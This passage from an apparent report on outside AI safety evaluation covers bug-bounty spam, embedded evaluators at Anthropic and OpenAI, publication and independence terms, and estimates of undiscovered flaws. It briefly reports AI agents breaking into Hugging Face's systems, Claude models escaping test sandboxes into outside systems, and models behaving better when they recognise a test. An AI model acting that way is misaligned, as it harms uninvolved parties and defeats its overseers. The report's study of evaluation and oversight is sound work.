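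Verifying the answers before filtering helps, but it is safer to check them again afterwards, when there are far fewer questions. *KMMMU* (2026) describes a test based on Korean exams, made by taking a pool of 68,214 manually verified questions and keeping only the 3,466 that none of four models could answer. If 1% of the answers in the pool were still wrong, those 682 questions could make up a fifth of the final test. *SABRE* (2026) describes a test of models that interpret images, in which a model's failure counts only as a sign of difficulty and humans must verify every question that passes the filter.

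HLE could probably have afforded an hour of expert time for each of its 2,500 final questions. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would have cost $125,000, a quarter of the prize money. The experts should solve each question before they see the official answer, because a fluent explanation can persuade a tired reader that a wrong answer is right.

Statistical checks can show which questions to review first. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts such methods to flag suspect questions for revision. A cruder check looks for questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one. Reflection AI dropped such questions when it prepared training data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

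A person should check the flagged questions, because dropping them automatically would be a mistake in some calls for submissions. The Inverse Scaling Prize, for example, was set up to collect such questions, and the rule would have removed its winning entries.

Such checks also miss errors that every model shares and errors copied from older tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in well-known test sets reappear in later ones, sometimes in many variants, because people who reuse the old sets assume their answers are correct. An organiser who accepts adapted material should ask contributors where each answer came from.

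### What AI-written submissions did to open calls

HLE's contributors at least had to write a question that several models got wrong. Most calls for contributions have no such requirement, and with language models, producing a plausible entry now takes almost no effort. The clearest figures come from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has run a bounty for security flaws since 2019 and used to consider it a success.

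In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the project was getting about two security reports a week. About 20% of the reports in 2025 were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. The other three quarters were wrong but not obviously slop. Stenberg suspected that many of these were also AI-written but couldn't be sure, and a maintainer had to read them all.

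He tried several remedies before ending the bounty in January 2026, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used it. Public shaming helped a little, but banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day.

Google has also paused a bounty for open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as ITPro reported.

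Stenberg later reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports to curl had stopped being a problem by April, even though almost every report now involved AI. The table gives his figures along with some arithmetic.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for valid reports | Yes | No |
| Reports per week | About 2 | About 4 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
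| Reports read for each confirmed vulnerability | About 20 | 6 or 7 |
| Reports per week that weren't vulnerabilities | About 1.9 | About 3.4 |

Ending the payments may have driven away people gambling on a reward. But AI tools improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better tools therefore probably explain much of the change. Stenberg's poll was informal, and he didn't ask which projects paid for reports.

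The maintainers' workload still went up. They now read more reports that aren't vulnerabilities than they did in 2025, though many of these describe another kind of real bug. They also have to fix far more vulnerabilities, and Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 in 2026. Detailed duplicate reports have become common too, presumably because many people run similar tools on the same code. For a safety bounty, the next bottleneck may therefore be the staff who fix problems rather than those who judge reports.

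Refusing outside reports has also become riskier. A project that receives four reports a week, with 15.5% confirmed, would miss about 32 real vulnerabilities a year if it stopped accepting reports. Stenberg points out that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

### Whom each remedy shuts out

An open call is meant to reach people the organiser doesn't already know, but nearly every measure against bad entries also makes it harder for those people to get in.

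| Remedy | What it does well | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, returned if the entry is good | Makes mass submission expensive | Students, people in poorer countries and anyone who can't pay online |
| Invitation or reputation | Cuts the number of entries the most | Newcomers, unless they have another way to build a record |
| Required reproduction | Removes claims that nobody can confirm | People without enough computing or model access, and those with a theoretical argument |
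| Disclosure of AI use | Helps reviewers know what to check | Honest users of AI, including people who use it to write in a second language |
| Automated judge | Handles any volume at little cost | People whose entry is correct but unusual in form |

Requiring a deposit reduces the incentive to send junk. Suppose a bounty pays $5,000 and somebody sends AI-written reports that are valid 1% of the time. If the reports cost nothing to write, each is worth $50 on average, so it pays to send as many as possible. With a $60 deposit that is lost when a report is invalid, the sender loses about $9 per report on average.

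A careful newcomer who is right 15% of the time gains about $700 per report on average, but will typically lose five or six deposits (about $340) before the first success, which is a lot for a student. An organiser could return the deposit for any honest and well-documented mistake, though somebody would then have to judge the reporter's honesty as well as the report's validity. The organiser should also give lost deposits to a third party, so that it doesn't profit from rejecting reports.

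Where a claim can be tested, the best first check seems to be requiring a demonstration that reviewers can reproduce. Famous and unknown researchers then have to meet the same standard. OpenAI encourages this without requiring it, by offering a bonus for demonstrations its engineers can reproduce. The requirement won't reduce the number of submissions for long, because AI tools can increasingly write working demonstrations. It also doesn't help with essays or grant proposals, which have nothing to run.

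Disclosure of AI use is the weakest of the five. Curl's experience suggests that people stop telling the truth as soon as it counts against them, and when nearly everyone uses AI, a "yes" is not very informative. A rule that holds contributors responsible for their work is more useful. Inspect Evals lets contributors use AI to write code but requires them to answer reviewers' questions themselves, which takes a serious newcomer very little effort.

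Automated judges can make a similar mistake to HLE's by rewarding entries that fit the rule over entries that are right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that older automatic judges and format checkers had sometimes accepted a response for meeting a surface requirement and rejected one that served the purpose better. Entrants can also have their own AI revise an entry until a similar judge scores it highly. The judge should therefore only sort entries or reject clear failures, and entrants should be able to appeal to a person, as in Gray Swan's contest.

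Using reputation to limit how many reports people can send does less harm than using it to decide whether they can send any. For example, a new entrant might have one report under review at a time until the organiser accepts one, and five at a time after that. This needs an identity check or a small deposit on the first report, because people could otherwise get around the limit by opening new accounts. The organiser could also reserve a fixed number of expert hours each month for first-time entrants, so that a large number of reports from established entrants doesn't delay their reviews.

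## Agreeing on access, disclosure, credit and independence

An expert reviewer is of little use if they can't see the system or publish what they find. The organiser and the outsiders should settle these terms before the work starts, because once the results are in, each side knows which terms would suit it.

### How much outsiders can see

The easiest access to grant is the public interface that every customer uses, which was all that OpenAI's ChatGPT contest needed. But the model's filters stay on, so testers often can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. Access without safeguards removes that doubt, but testers usually have to pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement, as in Gray Swan's private tests. Open weights give the most access, but they are available only for models that the developer has chosen to publish.

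A lab can also have outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months as "embedded evaluators", with a desk and access to its systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. By then, the lab may have been using it internally for a long time, and some of the worst accidents could happen during that period. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those by sending prompts. Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

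Evaluators embedded in a lab can compare test results with records of what the model did in real use, but their presence doesn't improve the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test.

Outside researchers also need enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

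### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment that day, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of testing organisations. The signatories wanted evaluators to have:

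- independence from the lab, including no other significant business with it and no pay that depends on the findings;
- colleagues from several organisations, with freedom to say where they disagree;
- the right to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as the lab's own senior risk assessors, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

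Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on the day the letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The choice conflicts with the letter's first condition because the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

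METR's arrangement came closer to the letter's terms. In October, six of its staff received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see the models' architecture, a restriction the letter's exceptions wouldn't cover. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

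In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The table compares four arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The information on Anthropic comes from Reuters. Transluce's terms come from its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and press reports.

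| Evaluator | Size or length | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Most systems open to Anthropic's risk assessors | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Information for a review of chemical and biological risks | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
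| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who co-ran the AI Alignment Prize, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

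Limits on conversations may matter as much as limits on data. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

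A list of approved contacts could keep evaluators from meeting anyone who knows about a problem. Suppose that five of 500 employees know about one and OpenAI approves 30 people for interviews. If it picked them at random, the chance that the list included at least one of the five would be about 27%. A manager who wanted to hide the problem could easily leave all five off the list, and a well-meaning manager might do the same by choosing senior staff who are good at explaining things. Evaluators should therefore pick some of their own interviewees, perhaps at random from a staff list.

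Employees must also feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other staff now have a reason to say less. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would protect the staff and the company.

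### Who answers for a test that goes wrong

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. It described the tests as misconfigured. In their own disclosures, Meta and Google named tests run with Irregular, an outside security firm.

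When a lab supplies the model and a contractor helps to run the test, each may assume that the other has checked the test environment. The lab should remain partly responsible, because it knows most about what its model can do and can withhold the model until someone has shown that the environment is isolated from outside systems. The contractor should be responsible for the parts it built. The two should also agree in advance who will warn the people whose systems the model enters and who will pay for the damage, since those people had no say in the test.

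Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. These pauses gave the companies time to make repairs, but future contracts still need to specify who inspects the environment, who monitors the test and who can stop it. A trial run with a harmless program that tries to reach the internet would be a simple first check.

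ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court may therefore help decide how far a lab is responsible for its agents, at least when the lab runs the tests itself.

Outside testers need good security too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. In a separate first scan of its own tests, it found no sign that agents had hacked anyone else. Labs can reasonably expect good security from evaluators who hold their secrets, but strict requirements favour a company like Accenture over a small non-profit. A lab that wants small evaluators could lend them secure equipment, as OpenAI is doing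 for Transluce.

### What outsiders may publish

METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic shows what outside evaluators can learn from deep access, and how much of it may stay secret. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

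Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedding commitment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, whereas the October terms allow only narrow redactions, so METR's later reports will be a better test of those terms.

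In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that outside judgement can't replace published evidence. An accountant can audit a company because accounting has settled rules, but the study of whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods. Researchers often can't tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at safety tests, and other researchers need the evidence to work out what good methods would be. Her argument is strongest for alignment tests and incident reports, and weaker for training methods that would help a competitor more than a safety researcher. For those methods, a lab could show the full evidence to a second evaluator, who would be free to say publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion.

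Outsiders have published conclusions that a lab might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms include two less obvious restrictions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This protects the company from having rumours repeated, but an insider may be most needed for the facts that are hardest to establish independently. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though problems with such models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. The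 full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but the public won't know what it contains.

Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Every evaluator could do the same, because the list reveals no secrets and it is useful for readers to know about a refusal.

Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix an ordinary flaw before they publish. After finding that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, on 28 November. A fixed period stops a company from delaying publication forever, but it suits only flaws that someone can repair. If a method for getting weapons advice will still work after 90 days, the tester should publish that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but keep the method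 private.

### Protecting people whom nobody invited

Embedded evaluators have a contract, but somebody who tests a chatbot from home may be breaking the company's terms of service, and could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to take legal action over safety research done in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts, it could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

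Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute for a safe harbour, partly because the company picks the researchers. A safe harbour should depend on what people do, such as avoiding other users' data and reporting flaws promptly, because attackers could also claim to be researchers. It shouldn't excuse anyone who causes real damage.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who sent them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models, as it did in Gray Swan's agent contest, so a tester who tells only one company may leave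 the rest exposed.

Adoption has been partial. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than ordinary security flaws, but not general jailbreaks. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but only for evaluators whom a lab has already given access. An organiser that can't wait for an industry standard can copy the legal promise into its own rules in a paragraph.

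### Whether to release the model itself

Publishing a model's weights settles most disputes about access and would remove much of the power that labs now have over evaluators. Critics don't need the lab's approval, the lab can't punish them by withdrawing access, and other researchers can repeat their work on exactly the same model. Users can also adapt the model to languages and needs that its developer ignored.

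The case against release is that nobody can undo it. A company can fix a model on its own servers when a tester finds a flaw, but it can't fix the copies on other people's computers, where attackers may already have removed the safeguards. The best reports from a bounty for an open model may therefore describe dangers that the organiser can no longer do much about.

The disagreement is mostly about how much a release adds to what attackers can already do, and whether defenders gain as much. If equally capable models are already available for free, one more adds little risk and outside researchers still benefit. If the model would be the best freely available tool for attacking computer systems, the danger is much greater, and it may make sense to wait until defenders have used it to find and fix flaws. Developers should test for this danger before release with outsiders who are allowed to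 retrain the model, since attackers will retrain it too.

Organisers can often avoid the choice. The backdoor competition needed only small models, and open testing tools such as Inspect are useful even to people who can't see a lab's weights. But small models and open tools can't replace access to the largest models.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who hires them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That leaves the problem of who should pay. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment, though labs let it use their models for free in its evaluations and research. Transluce isn't taking money for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

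Donations can come from the same source as fees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all without conditions. That means 38% came from people at companies it might assess. For the OpenAI pilot, the bigger worry might be bias in favour of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Because Transluce publishes the figures, readers can take them into account, which they couldn't do if it only called itself independent.

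Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks disclosure isn't enough. He traces links between investors in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support, with staff moving between all three. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find which ways of giving do the most good. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell were in the AI companies' position. His evidence is about how the field is structured and doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Some of these donors give because AI frightens them, which could push evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance. But his main point is about whether the public can trust the results, and it would hold even if every evaluator were fair.

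Transluce follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could pass it while negotiating a much larger salary with the company whose model they are judging. He also says the standard can't deal with evaluators who soften a report because they hope the lab will invite them back.

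The prospect of a job at the lab is an easier problem to solve than the need for future access. Evaluators could declare any job talks, leave the assessment if talks begin, and wait a fixed time before joining the lab. Few people have the right skills, and a long wait would put off some of them because labs pay far more than non-profits. Labs also hire their critics for good reasons, but each hire removes someone who could have criticised them from outside. Future access is harder because the lab chooses whom to invite. A government body or an industry fund could instead choose the evaluators and pay them for several years at a time, whatever they find. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project followed a similar principle for research grants, and OpenAI says the gift did not influence the selection.

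### Credit, ownership and unpaid work

METR and Transluce protect their independence by working without pay from labs, and other funders cover their salaries. A student who spends weeks on a contest entry has no such income, so organisers shouldn't cite these groups to justify leaving students unpaid. Pay threatens independence when it depends on the result or when the evaluator can't afford to lose the customer, and a fixed fee for a student's time can avoid both problems.

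Authorship can partly replace payment. For most questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the writers received only co-authorship. That may help someone applying for a job, but a list of nearly 1,000 contributors shows little about what each person did. A short public record of who wrote, checked or corrected each item would take little work and be more useful to contributors.

Contributors also need to know who will own their work. InnoCentive's clients gave up any right to entries they rejected, which is a good default for contests. Tests of AI models need a different rule, because a lab that keeps a copy can train its next model on them, making a high score much less meaningful. An outside team should therefore keep ownership of its tests and limit how the lab may use them. For open-source work, a public licence already settles most of these questions. Ideas are the hardest to protect, and EleutherAI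 accepted the risk that others would use its public discussions without credit, but a project should tell people about this risk before they post.

### How diverse the outsiders are

Contributors from many countries can still have similar educations, so the count of countries that organisers usually cite is incomplete evidence of diversity. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from 50 countries, but most were researchers or had graduate degrees. That suited an exam at the limit of academic knowledge, but the same people would be a poor panel for judging how a chatbot treats people who left school at 16.

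A count of applicants also doesn't show who gets the money. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries and funded projects in eight. That gap could have arisen without bias by AISI. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country with one application had a 92.5% chance of getting nothing, and a country with ten had a 46% chance. AISI could settle whether there was bias by publishing the number of applications and awards for each country. The Systemic Safety Grants were more clearly local, since few of the projects listed a university outside the UK.

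Embedded evaluation draws on an even narrower group. Of the first 57 people in the AI Evaluator Forum's list of notable signatories, 21 give a university post: fourteen in the United States, four in Britain, two in Canada and one in Sweden. The signatories include people known for work on discrimination and mental health, so they aren't all from one school of thought. But several run organisations that labs might hire as evaluators. One signatory, Rajiv Dattani, has personal links to two organisations that OpenAI chose: he sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

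Such links reduce the value of a second opinion. If four evaluators answer the same question and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.6 independent evaluators (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so they may check one another even less than that.

The kind of diversity an organiser needs depends on the work. Nationality and language mattered in the bias tests that Humane Intelligence ran across nine countries. A group trying to solve a theoretical problem in alignment needs people who approach it differently, and economists from different countries may differ less than an economist and a biologist from the same town. An organiser can assess how diverse the applicants are with a few optional questions about their country, field, previous funding and how they heard of the call. The last question may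 be the most useful, because a call that reaches everyone through the same few mailing lists will mostly find people who already know each other.

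## Measuring what outsiders added beyond in-house teams and AI agents

To judge a call for outside contributions, an organiser has to compare the results with what it would have had without the call. This once meant considering only what its own staff could have done with the same time and money, but the organiser now also has to consider what AI agents could have done.

### What the usual counts leave out

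The number of entries mostly reflects how well a contest was publicised. OpenAI's feedback contest drew 1,500 entries, but one researcher thought the company had learned nothing valuable from them. The number of prizes is an even worse measure of what outsiders added, because the organiser decides how many to award and may pay for ideas it already had, as ARC did in its ELK contest.

A published paper has at least passed independent review, but reviewers are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. They add that AI has made papers easy to produce, so a developer can submit many and mention only those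 accepted.

### Measures that come closer

The share of findings that were new to the organiser is more informative, but staff have to write down what they already know before they open the entries. Otherwise they may believe they knew an idea all along, or exaggerate how new it was to justify the budget. Staff might also have made a new finding themselves three months later, in which case the outsiders contributed three months' extra warning.

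The organiser should then check whether anybody used the finding. For flaws, *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines "remediation coverage" as the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number identified. If staff can fix only 25 flaws a year and already have 40 waiting, ten more reports from outsiders will mostly lengthen the list, though they may still help the organiser decide whether to release the system. For research, the organiser should look for evidence beyond a citation that a lab changed its training or testing because of the work, or that another researcher built on it.

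The cost per used result should include staff time. Suppose a contest pays $40,000 in prizes, and staff spend 500 hours at $120 an hour on rules, questions, judging and follow-up. The total is $100,000, or $500 per entry if the contest draws 200 entries. If staff use four results, each one costs $25,000. That would be cheap for a method that a lab adopts in training, but expensive if the four results are bugs that an employee could have found in a week.

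When a call is meant to bring people into the field, the organiser should count how many contributors are still active in it two years later. As with fellowships, the count means little without a comparison group.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software, in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed, and another team then searches the same code.

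Suppose an organiser's staff find 40 flaws in a model, outsiders find 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the staff's flaws. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 30 are also half of the total, so

total = a × b / overlap = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

where a and b are the numbers that each group found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 10 that nobody has seen. The outsiders added 10 flaws to the staff's list, and this figure is a simple count that doesn't depend on the estimate. The total of 60 has a standard error of about five from chance alone.

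The same numbers can be used to compare the outsiders' work with a second search by staff. Staff found 20 of the 30 flaws that outsiders found, or two thirds. If a second staff search were independent of the first, it would find about two thirds of the 20 flaws staff had missed, or 13, which is more than the 10 the outsiders added. Staff would probably look in many of the same places, though, and find fewer. An organiser could check by asking a few employees who took no part in the first search to do a new one.

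Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many people are missing from official records. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for using the method, and safety tests can easily violate all of them. The table shows how these violations would affect the estimate of 60.

| Condition | How a safety test might break it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
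| The groups search independently | Both start from the same published attacks, so the overlap rises to 25 | 48 |
| The groups search independently | Duplicates earn nothing, so outsiders report only 5 of the 20 shared flaws | 120 |
| Judges can match the two lists | Judges recognise only 15 of the 20 shared flaws, because the wording differs | 80 |
| The set of flaws stays the same | Staff fix half of their flaws before the outsiders start | 80 |
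| Every flaw is equally easy to find | Both groups find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones | Too low |

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this method underestimates the total when appearing in one source makes a case more likely to appear in the other, and overestimates it when appearing in one makes this less likely. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* calls people "trap-shy" if they avoid a second survey after taking part in the first. Similarly, a bounty that doesn't pay for duplicates makes a problem that has already been reported less likely to be reported again. An organiser using this method should therefore pay for duplicates during the trial, keep the staff's list secret and test a single frozen version of the model.

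Differences in difficulty are harder to avoid. Suppose a model has 30 easy flaws and 70 hard ones, and each group has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each group then finds 34 flaws on average, including 25 that both find. The formula estimates a total of 46 flaws, of which the groups have found 43. The organiser would conclude that about three flaws remain, when the true number is 57. Staff are also most likely to need help with the hard flaws.

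Experience with software inspections supports this. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam say in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real projects don't fully meet the method's conditions, so it underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An organiser with plenty of entrants could get round this limit by randomly dividing them into several teams.

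The method may not suit automated searches at all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects it for fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program many unusual inputs until it crashes. It's often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and the searches aren't independent. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty, since one attack can work for many different requests. Unless outsiders had a reason to hide duplicates, an organiser should usually treat the estimate of unseen flaws as a minimum. The organiser then has good reason to keep searching if the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it's low.

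### When agents compete with human ideas

The comparison can also include AI agents. This matters because in Palisade's hacking trial, an off-the-shelf agent solved as many challenges as the best outside entrant. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the comparison to alignment research. It tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weights models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

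Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. It then posted the result for the other four to build on. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. A method that damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified, and one that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero.

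The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for each failure. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose to test further still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. All the contributors had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and were paid $150 an hour. They could see the rules, the benchmark names and worked examples, and could use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas. For each idea, they described a training method in a web form. The research team implemented each method and ran it three times, but contributors could not revise their methods after seeing the results.

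The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

Anthropic, where part of the team worked, says it views this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a workflow in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. One reason is that the agents could learn from failed attempts and the humans couldn't. Another is that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck, while the humans had about four ideas per failure. If both groups had drawn independent ideas from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.

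The results on deception also depend on whether the agents are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Both used the same basic mechanism of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

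Even so, the agents' extra attempts were cheap. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960. That is less than the $1,200 for one human idea that took the full eight hours. An organiser who already has good benchmarks now has little reason to hold a contest for methods that raise scores on them.

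The benchmarks still take a lot of work. When agents could see their score on only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), they closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, the same method closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Chen and colleagues first called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate, because the agents needed somebody to define and measure the failure first.

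### When nobody can supply a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents less well-defined work. They took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions that members of their team had helped write. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the expected data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

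The main experiments also used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the surrounding software. They also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering for the research. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

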